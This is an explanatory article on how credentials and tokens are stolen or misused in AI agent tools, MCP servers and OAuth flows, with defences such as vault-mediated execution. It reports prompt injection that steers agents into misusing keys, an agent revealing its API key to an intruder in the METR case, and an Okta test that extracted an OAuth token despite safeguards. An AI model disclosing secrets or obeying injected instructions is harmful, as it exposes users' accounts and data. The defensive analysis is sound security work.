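# Abuse of credentials and tokens in AI agent tools, connectors and orchestration layers

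## How agents receive and use credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, changing a file in a code repository or querying a database, and other programs carry them out. The services that receive these requests require a credential, such as a password, an API key or a token, as proof of permission. A person supplies the proof by logging in, but an agent often runs unattended and its requests pass through several programs, so someone has to store credentials where those programs can reach them. An attacker who copies a stored credential, or who can direct a program that holds one, can do whatever the credential permits.

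Companies have mostly fitted agents into their existing credential arrangements. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest lend them employees' credentials. When several agents share one key, nobody can tell from the service's logs which agent acted.

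A company might give its employees an assistant that reads their mail and files tickets in a separate system where the support team tracks its work. An employee might then ask it to find the complaints that came in overnight and open a ticket for each.

### Keys, tokens and their limits

The ticket system in this example accepts an API key, a long random string that an administrator creates once and pastes into whatever program needs it. The key typically represents an account or a whole company and works until someone deletes it. It does not identify which employee made a request. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that keys of this kind suit single users and manual set-up, but offer no standard way for a user to log in, consent and link an account.

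The mail service uses OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account at another service without sharing the password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, list what goes wrong when users hand over the password instead. The application has to keep a copy of it, usually in readable form. It gets far more of the account than it needs. And the user can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. (Their text is still a draft, at version 17 in October 2026, though developers already build on it.)

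OAuth involves four parties. The resource owner is the person who owns the account, here the employee. The client is the application that wants access. The authorization server logs the person in and issues tokens, and the resource server hosts the data and accepts those tokens. The same company may run both servers.

The client receives an access token, which it sends with each request. The token usually works for a limited time; the sample response in the OAuth draft gives it an hour. The client treats the token as an opaque string. The resource server either queries the authorization server about the token or reads the permissions from the token itself and verifies a signature over them. When the access token expires, the client can present a refresh token, a longer-lived token that obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. The client sends refresh tokens only to the authorization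 server, not to the services that handle daily requests. A thief who has a refresh token, and the client's secret if there is one, can keep obtaining new access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, without further proof of identity. Its expiry, scope and audience limit the damage if it is stolen. The scope is the set of actions and data that the token permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. OAuth leaves each authorization server to define its own scopes, so a client can request a narrow permission only if the service offers one. The resource server has to enforce the scopes. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token, and no other service should accept it.

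### One request, from the user to the mailbox

The employee has signed in to the AI application, which holds a login session for her. Her request goes to the orchestration layer, the software that plans the agent's steps, routes tool calls and hands tasks to other agents. The orchestration layer sends her text and a list of available tools to the language model. If another company runs the model, the orchestration layer also sends an API key for that company's service. The model returns a structured tool call with the name of a mail-search tool and a time range. The model doesn't need to see a credential for the mailbox during this exchange.

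Next, the orchestration layer looks up the employee's connector, which is a stored link between the AI application and an outside account, together with the credential for using it. Here, that credential is an access token for the mail tool server. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent and usually holds the credentials those tools need. The application sends the tool call to the server with the access token in the request header. The server checks that the token is still valid, that its scope covers reading, and that its audience is this server only.

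The mail service would not normally accept the token that the application sent, so the tool server uses a second access token, which it obtained from the mail provider when the employee linked her mailbox. The mail service checks this second token and returns the messages.

Huang, Dai and colleagues point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) that backend systems authenticate only the tool server and have no information about the agent behind it or the reason for a call. In the mail example, the token identifies whose mailbox it opens, but it does not show whether the search came from the employee, a colleague who reached the same tool server, or a sentence in a message the model had read earlier.

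Once the model has the messages, it writes a tool call for each ticket. These calls go to a second tool server, which holds the company-wide API key for the ticket system. The ticket system receives the same key for every employee, so only the tool server can check whether this employee may file tickets in this project.

The morning's work depends on seven credentials, of which the employee has seen only her own login.

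| Credential | Holder | Accepted by | Stops working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login session | Employee's browser | AI application | At logout or timeout |
| API key for the language model | Orchestration layer | Model provider | When an administrator deletes it |
| Access token for the mail tool server | Connector | Mail tool server | After about an hour |
| Refresh token for the mail tool server | Connector | The tool server's authorization server | On expiry or revocation |
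| Access token for the mailbox | Mail tool server | Mail service | After about an hour |
| Refresh token for the mailbox | Mail tool server | Mail provider's authorization server | On expiry or revocation |
| API key for tickets | Ticket tool server | Ticket system | When an administrator deletes it |

### How the application obtains a token

The connector got its tokens when the employee pressed a button to connect her mail. Pressing it started OAuth's authorization-code flow, the usual way for an application to get a token on a user's behalf.

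The application must first register as a client with the authorization server. Registration gives it a public client identifier and records its redirect address, the web address to which the authorization server will later return the user's browser. Developers used to do this by hand, once for each service, but that is impractical for an AI application that may connect to a new tool server every day. Dynamic client registration lets the application register itself with a single web request. A newer method, the client ID metadata document, uses a web address as the client identifier, and the authorization server fetches the application's name and redirect addresses from that address.

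Then the flow runs as follows.

1. The application generates a long random string, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, the code challenge. It opens the employee's browser at the authorization server and passes along its client identifier, its redirect address, the scope it wants, a random state value and the challenge. It keeps the verifier to itself.
2. The authorization server logs the employee in and asks whether she approves. Her password goes to this server and never to the application.
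3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the redirect address with a temporary authorization code and the same state value. The application compares the state with the one it generated and discards the response if they differ.
4. The application sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server, outside the browser.
5. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. On a match it issues an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.

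Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where page scripts or the browsing history could expose it. The code still passes through the browser, so the rest of the flow is designed to make a leaked code useless.

The authorization server sends the code to the redirect address. Under OAuth 2.1 it must reject any address that differs from a registered one, except that the port number may differ when the address points to the user's own machine. The state value ties the response to the browser session in which the request began, so that an attacker cannot insert his own response into the employee's session and connect her assistant to the wrong account. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ties the request to the later exchange using a one-time secret, the verifier, and a hash of it, the challenge. Someone who watches the browser traffic sees the challenge and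 the code, but cannot recover the verifier from the challenge and so cannot exchange the code for a token.

PKCE matters more for agents than for ordinary websites. A website can keep a client secret on its own server and present it in step 4. A desktop application or command-line tool runs on the user's machine, and Hardt and colleagues tell implementers to assume that anyone can extract a secret built into it. OAuth 2.1 therefore requires PKCE in nearly all cases, and lets a client rely on it instead of the state value once the client has confirmed that the server supports PKCE.

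In the mail example, the flow runs twice. First, the AI application obtains a token for the mail tool server. Then the tool server, acting as a client, sends the employee through the mail provider's own login to obtain a token for her mailbox. Zhou and colleagues found this two-flow arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth-protected tool servers they could test end to end. Even when each flow is correct on its own, the software that joins them can mismatch the users or clients between the two flows.

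All of these checks protect the token only until the application receives it. After that, a copy of a bearer token works as well as the original.

### The Model Context Protocol and its authorization rules

Many tool servers now share a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which an AI application calls tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. That count includes automated and repeated downloads, so it is a poor measure of the number of users.

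MCP defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application that the user sees, and it contains the orchestration layer or connects to it. An MCP client inside the host manages the connection to one or more MCP servers, which provide the tools. In the mail example, the AI application reaches both tool servers through its client.

Where an MCP server gets its credentials depends on whether it is local or remote. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). The server runs inside the same trust boundary as the host. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, local servers should not use the OAuth flow and should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a process receives when it starts. A remote server listens on the network and answers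 over HTTP. Anyone who can reach its address can send it a request, so it needs the same protections as any other web service.

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for local integration. As remote servers became more common, the maintainers added rules in four steps.

In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) gained its first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1. The framework required clients to use the authorization-code flow with PKCE and recommended dynamic client registration.

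The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens, and required them to publish the location of the authorization server that issues those tokens. It also addressed a risk specific to clients that connect to many servers. If the employee connects her assistant to a second tool run by a dishonest operator, and the assistant sends that tool an access token that the mail tool server also accepts, the operator could use the token to read her mail. Since June 2025, the client has had to name the intended server when it requests a token, so that the authorization server can issue a token for that server only. The server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient, and it may not forward the client's token to another service, a practice called token passthrough.

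According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, naming the server binds the token to it only when the authorization server supports the feature. Clients must send the name regardless, and some authorization servers may ignore it.

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made client ID metadata documents a recommended method of registration (*Key Changes*, 2025). It also let a server ask for more scope when a task needs it. An assistant can therefore start with permission to read mail and request permission to send it only when the employee first asks for a reply.

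According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, deprecates dynamic client registration but keeps it available for older authorization servers. Clients must now store their registration credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never present them to a different one. The most consequential addition for token theft guards against mix-ups between authorization servers. An AI application deals with many of these servers, and a hostile one may try to get the application to send it a code that an honest one issued. The application therefore records which authorization server it is dealing with before the flow begins. If the response in step 3 names an issuer, the application must compare it with the recorded server and stop if they differ. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), this kind of attack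 is more prevalent in MCP than elsewhere because one client commonly connects to many servers.

The new check still has a gap. Authorization servers should include their name in the response but need not, and if a server neither includes it nor has announced that it will, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that all of the July changes have been known in OAuth deployments for years. That is an advantage, because operators of existing login systems can apply them without inventing anything. It also means that MCP grew for its first year and a half without protections that were already available.

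Authorization in MCP is still optional, and a remote server that supports it "should" conform to the specification, which in standards language is weaker than "must". Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% relied on a static token or API key. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% figure overstates how much real data is exposed. The team also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in full and found at least one flaw in every one.

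### The confused deputy

A request can pass every check described so far and still have the wrong outcome, even though its token is genuine and unexpired, has a scope that covers the action, and has reached the right audience. Programmers ran into the reason for this long before the web.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging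 output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the user gained access through the compiler without anyone having decided to allow it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy, as the term is now used, is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can get to act for them.

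Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to SYSX. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

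His own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A user gives the compiler a capability for her output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler uses it to write the output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, so she cannot start the attack.

The ticket tool server has the same problem as the compiler in Hardy's example. It holds a key to every project in the company and accepts a project name from whoever calls it. If an employee names a project she has no right to see, the ticket system accepts the request because the key is valid. OAuth reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The token for an employee's mailbox gives access only to her mail, which is much better than a key to everyone's. But the token still doesn't specify which message to use within that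 mailbox. The text of the tool call does that separately, and Hardy objected to this separation between naming a resource and having the right to use it. In an agent, a language model writes the tool call after reading text from strangers, and that text can influence which message it names.

Credential abuse in systems like this one results from four kinds of failure. First, a secret can leak. If the ticket key turns up in a configuration file or a log, anyone who finds it can use it, because the ticket system accepts the key from whoever presents it. Second, an authorization server can issue a token to the wrong party if an attacker breaks one of the links between browser, redirect address and code. Third, a credential holder can act for the wrong party, as Hardy's compiler did. The mail assistant might do this because of prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the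 model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A complaint that arrived overnight could contain such text. Fourth, an attacker can breach a store of tokens. The firm that runs the AI application keeps connectors for all its customers in one place, so an intruder there can open those customers' mailboxes without attacking their own systems.

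## Secrets in prompts, configuration files and logs

A key can leak without anyone attacking the service that accepts it. Suppose the ticket connector breaks, and the employee pastes the company's ticket key into the chat so that the assistant can carry on. The orchestration layer sends the whole conversation, including the key, to the language model, and typically sends it again at every later turn. The application saves the conversation so that she can reopen it later, and a monitoring tool may record each exchange for the developers. The assistant may also copy the key into code it writes to file the tickets, or into notes it keeps for later sessions. Within minutes, the key is in several systems that were designed to store and retrieve text rather than keep it secret.

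*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from such a moment to a breach into five stages.

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret into a chat message, prompt template, source file, notebook, tool definition or MCP server configuration.
2. Propagation: software copies the secret into the model's context (the text the model receives with each request), conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
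3. Trigger: something prompts the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. It may be prompt injection, a malicious reply from a tool, an attempt to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution: a service accepts the secret and does what it permits, such as reading or deleting data, publishing something or running up a computing bill.
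5. Persistence: the secret goes on working outside the agent, the session and the company's control.

Developers introduce secrets too, usually while setting up a tool. A local MCP server takes its credentials from its environment, and the host that supplies them often reads them from the configuration file that lists the user's servers. The security company GitGuardian (2026) reports that MCP server documentation often recommends writing credentials straight into that file. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes a safer arrangement, in which the client obtains an OAuth token when it needs one, stores it in a vault and puts only a reference to it in the configuration.

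Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the source code. But programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they start, so an agent that can run commands can print them, and the printed values then enter the model's context as a tool result. Error messages can also expose secrets this way. When a database connection fails, the message may include the connection string, which often contains the password. The password then enters the model's context when the agent reads the message to work out what went wrong, and it is also saved in the log.

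OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure" (MCP01) first in its beta top ten for MCP. The entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets in model memory or protocol logs, which attackers may retrieve through prompt injection, compromised context or debug traces. The ranking reflects the drafters' judgement, not a count of incidents.

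### What secret scanners count

Secret scanners search text for strings that look like credentials. Some types are easy to recognise because the provider gives all its keys the same prefix. For some types, the scanner can also contact the service to check whether the key still works.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub during 2025, 34% more than a year earlier. Secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Google API keys made up 19.2% of these and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases 14%. The next most common were keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which are web-search and page-reading services. The total of 24,008 combines very different risks, because a stolen search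 key costs its owner money, whereas a connection string can give access to a company's customer records.

The MCP figure is less than one in a thousand of the year's secrets. It also counts strings that may never have worked or may have stopped working. According to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, GitGuardian confirmed that about 2,100 of the strings (8.8%) were valid when it found them. The true share was probably higher, because many types of secret cannot be checked automatically. GitGuardian says that 46% of critical secrets across all its data are of types it cannot verify, such as passwords and private keys.

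GitGuardian's count of secrets for 2024 also differs between its reports. Kenney and colleagues quote the previous report, which put it at 23,770,171, but the chart in the new report shows about 21 million. The 34% growth fits the lower figure. Measured against the older one, growth would be about 21%. Kenney and colleagues point out that the detectors, the definition of a secret and the handling of duplicates all affect such totals. GitGuardian also sells secret detection, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem.

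GitGuardian found that commits co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public commits in general, but the comparison doesn't isolate the assistant's effect. People may use it more for new projects that connect to many outside services. Inexperienced people would also leak more keys with or without an assistant, and 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. GitGuardian says the human factor remains critical.

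Secrets are also found outside public code. In GitGuardian's data, 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, against 5.6% of public ones, and about 28% of incidents arise outside code, in collaboration and productivity tools. The Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through software packages and collected secrets from the machines it infected. GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of those machines. However, 59% of the infected machines were automated build servers, which need many credentials for their work, although GitGuardian presents the finding as evidence about developers' workstations.

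None of these numbers covers conversation histories or agents' memory, where much of the copying in the second stage takes place. The totals show that developers expose many credentials and often leave them valid. GitGuardian retested secrets that worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. Scanning can't establish how many of the exposed credentials attackers have used.

### Theft of keys to AI services

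A stolen language model key is worth money even if it doesn't give access to private data, because a thief can use it to run an expensive service at the owner's expense. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a growing underground market for AI accounts, with average advertised prices more than doubling during the year, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Advertised prices don't prove that accounts were sold, but Google saw more buyers as well as more sellers.

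An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from an infected computer. IT Brief Australia reports that Google found some operators now also collect the configuration files of coding assistants, which may hold API keys in readable form. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, relays a warning from the security company Symantec that one such program, Aoki, can take keys and tokens from several assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Aoki reads what the assistants have saved and does not exploit any flaw in them. Isshiki (一色, 2026), in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている*, notes that Symantec did not say how many victims there were or what the thieves did with the AI credentials.

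Attackers also use agents to collect secrets. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses, fixing their own technical problems and changing network addresses as they went. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Separately, Google found an exposed server that soon became a working dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

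Both cases show that an attacker can now search for leaked keys and test them with little effort, but neither shows agents running a whole attack alone. Google says it has not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and in the six-hour campaign the attacker broke into the cloud account before deploying the agents.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an unusually full account of losing an API key through an agent (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to the account METR uses for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately made the agents' dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the dashboard was "vibe-coded" (an AI tool wrote the code from the researcher's descriptions), and a fault in the code silently disabled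 the login, so anyone could open the dashboard for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the dashboard, he asked the agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The open dashboard let him address the agent as its user would, so he didn't need to hide an instruction in a document. He also added his own login key to the machine so that he could return. Over about three weeks, he used the stolen API key to consume roughly $600,000 worth of model credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

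The theft went unnoticed for several reasons. METR's staff regularly run very large evaluations and were used to odd error messages about usage limits. Their internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit those limits. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and it had no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

However, METR had sorted its credentials by sensitivity, and the compromised key gave access only to publicly available models. METR's investigation, which an outside security firm checked, found no compromise beyond that key. Afterwards, METR replaced every credential on the machine, tightened its rules on keeping company keys on personal equipment, and added spending alerts where it could.

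The case follows the five stages closely, except that the attacker hardly needed the second. The key was on a machine where the agent could access it, and a plain request was the trigger. Much of the damage came from persistence, because the key worked for weeks and the website had been open for days.

A well-trained model may still comply with such a request. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes a test in which researchers at Okta, an identity-management company, posed as an intruder who had taken over a user's messaging account. They got an agent built on the open-source tool OpenClaw to disclose an OAuth token despite the model's safeguards. Refusals may stop some attempts, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, and one success is enough to expose a key. Kenney and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on the model to enforce secrecy.

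### Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

Kenney and colleagues' remedy, which they call vault-mediated execution, is to make sure that the agent never has the key. In the mail example of the previous section, the model wrote a tool call and other software added the credential. But many agents also write and run code, and that code may run on a machine where keys are stored in files or environment variables. Vault-mediated execution keeps credentials separate from this code as well.

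An administrator creates a connector record in a vault, a protected store for secrets. The record contains the secret, the address of the service that should receive it and the name of the request header in which to send it. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, so even an agent under an attacker's complete control has no secret to print, save or post elsewhere. When the code makes a request, a trusted component outside the agent's environment compares the destination with the declared address. If they match, the component adds the secret before sending the request on. It sends requests to any other address without the secret.

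All five authors whose addresses appear on the paper work at Corvic AI, and they tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 inside the sandbox, the closed environment where the platform runs an agent's code. One used a connector for GitHub, and the other used a connector for FRED, a source of economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The team wrote down beforehand how a secure system should respond to each probe.

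Five of the 16 probes tested whether the vault tied the credential to the declared address, and one tested whether an authorised connector worked. The other ten, two for each check, looked for credentials in the process environment, credentials in files, disclosure to other addresses, a key visible to the calling code, and access to cloud metadata services. A program on a cloud machine can often get credentials for the machine's own account from a metadata service, which would let an agent bypass the vault.

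A test that finds no leaked key proves little if the sandbox has no network connection or the vault never sends a key. The team therefore included a positive control, in which a call to the declared service had to succeed. The negative controls were calls to echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and to services for which the connector held no key. The echoed requests had to contain no credential, and the other services had to return an error saying that authentication was missing.

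All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request and identified the account behind it, even though the calling code supplied no key. The team found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three echo services returned no key, and OpenAI's service reported missing authentication in both experiments. Requests to the metadata services of two cloud providers timed out after six seconds.

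The FRED connector did not work, however. FRED requires its key as a parameter in the web address, but the vault's record specified a header, so FRED returned an error that the key was missing. The result remains 16 out of 16 because Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. They call the failure safe because no key leaked. But it also weakens half of the evidence, because the error doesn't show whether the vault attached the key in the wrong place or attached nothing. The FRED experiment therefore had no successful positive control. The GitHub experiment provides stronger evidence, since the same connector authenticated to GitHub and sent no key to two echo services or an unrelated service.

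The probes were also fairly gentle, since they ran fixed code and nobody tried to manipulate a model into attacking the vault. The team did not test redirects from a declared address to another, capture of OAuth tokens during renewal, or a declared service that an attacker had taken over. They searched for known credential formats and could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its secrets or separates customers, which matters because a vault puts many keys in one place. According to Isshiki, the operator of the coding agent OpenCode announced in October 2026 that keys stored in its hosted console might have leaked.

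Kenney and colleagues also estimated how much a vault reduces each of eight threats. They rated the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings.

| Threat | Score without vault | Score with vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another address | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
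| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These ordinal scores rank threats but do not measure them, so a fall from 25 to 4 does not mean that 84% of the risk has gone. They are Kenney and colleagues' judgement of a design that their employer sells. The probes are directly relevant to only some rows, chiefly the two about credentials reaching another address or being present in the running environment. No probe tested pasted secrets, and the low score for that threat depends on people no longer pasting them. The employee with the broken ticket connector could still paste a key into the chat. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend software that detects and blocks credentials in chat messages and offers the user a connector instead. They also want logging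 tools to remove authorisation headers and any secrets in web addresses. Removing secrets from logged addresses is important for a service like FRED, since many web servers and proxies log the full address of each request.

### What an agent can do without seeing the key

With a vault, the score for connectors with too many permissions falls from 20 to 15, which is still the highest in that column of the table. A vault controls where a key goes, but it does not change what the service allows the key to do. In the GitHub experiment, the code only read account details. If the same key permitted deletion and the agent asked GitHub to delete a repository, the request would go to the declared address and the vault would still add the key.

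Prompt injection therefore remains a threat, because an attacker who never learns the key can still make the agent use it. A complaint in the employee's mailbox might contain text that leads the assistant to close every open ticket. The ticket system would receive a valid key from the right tool server, and a search of the logs would find no leaked secret.

A vault would also have only partly limited the METR theft. If it had covered the agent's calls to the model provider, the agent could not have revealed the key, and the attacker could not have used it from his own computers. He could still have run up usage through the open dashboard, but all his requests would then have passed through the researcher's machine, and switching it off would have stopped them.

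Kenney and colleagues want ordinary software, outside the model, to check each action before the vault adds a key. It would examine the type of request, the part of the service it addresses, the amount of data involved and the user's own rights. A person would have to approve deletions, transfers, publication and expensive calls. They also advise separate identities for reading and writing, so that an agent with a search task cannot change anything. In the example of the morning's complaints, such rules could forbid the assistant to close tickets, because the job only requires opening them. The rules would be less effective against a false complaint that leads the assistant to open a ticket, because the employee has allowed it to open tickets.

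## Attacks on the step that connects an account

A vault protects credentials that already exist, but an attacker can obtain a new one by interfering while an employee connects an account. The genuine authorization server then issues the attacker a valid token. The attacker usually targets the authorization code, because it passes through the browser.

The attacker needs few resources for this. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can send requests to public servers, run a website and persuade someone to click a link. They also assume that the servers, the encrypted connections and the victim's computer are sound.

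### Open registration

Suppose the authorization server for the mail tools lets any application register itself. The attacker registers one under the name "Mail Assistant", with a redirect address on his own website, and receives a valid client identifier. He builds a link to the server's login page that contains this identifier and the redirect address, and sends it to the employee, asking her to reconnect her mailbox. She logs in on the genuine page and approves the request. The server confirms that the redirect address matches the registered one and sends the authorization code there. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the mail tools as the employee.

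The addresses match because the attacker supplied both. The server lacked a check at registration, when it accepted an address on an unknown domain from an anonymous caller. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the flow and so has the verifier. The attacker then needs only the employee's approval.

Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a tool server that gives coding assistants access to error reports from running applications. Their disclosures led to nine entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven concern open registration.

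On some servers, the attacker doesn't need to register at all. If an authorization server doesn't check that a client identifier exists, he can make one up, and the consent page may then show the name of a familiar application. If the server compares redirect addresses loosely, he can use a real application's identifier with his own address. Of the 28 servers with loose comparison, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist on the registered site.

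### Missing or weakened PKCE

PKCE protects a flow that the employee's own application has started, in case the code leaks on its way back. A server undoes this protection if it accepts a request without a challenge, because it then has nothing to compare with the verifier later. It also does so if it accepts the "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself rather than a hash of it, so anyone who sees the request can complete the exchange.

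One server in the study, which let AI tools edit documents and projects, lacked PKCE and matched redirect addresses loosely. An attacker could write a link that sent the code to his own site and contained no challenge, then exchange the code without a verifier. Exact matching of the redirect address would have stopped him. Zhou and colleagues describe the missing PKCE as amplifying the attack, but mandatory PKCE alone would not have prevented it, because an attacker who writes the whole request can include a challenge computed from his own verifier.

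Mandatory PKCE is still useful because authorization codes also leak from flows that legitimate applications start. If a server doesn't require PKCE, the risk to its users depends partly on whether those applications use it anyway. An application that always sends a hashed challenge is still protected, as long as the server checks the verifier against it.

### A redirect address hidden in the state value

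When the mail tool server sends the employee to the mail provider's login, it must keep track of which AI application should receive the result. Some tool servers write that application's redirect address into the state value, which the provider returns unchanged. The value passes through the browser, so anyone who starts a connection can read and alter it.

Zhou and colleagues describe such a case in a tool server for managing projects and databases. The attacker starts a connection to obtain a genuine request, replaces the address inside the state with his own and sends the altered link to a victim. The victim logs in with the real identity provider, which correctly returns her browser to the tool server. The tool server then reads the attacker's address from the state and forwards the authorization code to it.

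The provider can't detect this because it checks only the tool server's own redirect address, which is correct. The tool server failed to check that the state was the one it had written, or that the address inside belonged to a registered client. Zhou and colleagues recommend storing the address in the server's own records and putting only an opaque reference in the state. Of the 81 servers that connected users to an outside service, 40 placed routing information in the state, and seven accepted an altered address.

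### A consent page that does not show the destination

The consent page is the employee's last chance to notice that something is wrong. If the page names "Mail Assistant" but doesn't show where the code will go, she can't tell her assistant from an impostor with the same name.

Desktop applications make this harder. They commonly receive the code by listening on a numbered port at localhost, an address that refers to the user's own machine. Another program on the same machine can listen on a different port and request a code in the real application's name. This attack requires a malicious program running on the employee's computer, which goes beyond Zhou and colleagues' general assumptions about the attacker. But a hidden destination also helps an attacker who uses an ordinary website, and that attack requires only a link. The team did not test how many users would notice a strange address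 if the page displayed it.

### A proxy with one identity for all its users

In the attacks described so far, the victim usually approves something, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one in which she may not see a consent page. The attack involves an MCP proxy server, a tool server that connects AI applications to another company's service. If that company's authorization server doesn't let clients register themselves, the proxy's operator registers once and uses the same client identifier for every user and every AI application. The proxy itself lets AI applications register freely.

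The attack then runs as follows.

1. The employee connects her assistant to her mailbox through the proxy. The mail provider asks whether the proxy may have access, and she approves.
2. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy's client identifier.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on his own site.
4. He sends the employee a link that starts a connection for this new client. When she clicks it, her browser arrives at the mail provider with the proxy's identifier and the cookie from step 2.
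5. The provider recognises the earlier approval, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
6. The proxy exchanges that code for a mailbox token. It then creates a code of its own for the new client and sends it to the registered address, which belongs to the attacker.
7. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token that the proxy accepts, and reads her mail through the proxy.

The employee approved the proxy, so the provider's record is accurate. But every AI application behind the proxy reaches the provider under the same identifier, so the provider can't distinguish a new application from an old one. The proxy has the information to distinguish them, but it did not request her approval for the new one. Like Hardy's compiler, it used its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who had none.

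To prevent this, the proxy must obtain separate consent for each client. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the provider. If a client is not on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. If the proxy records the user's decision in a cookie, the cookie must name the client, because a general record of consent would recreate the original fault.

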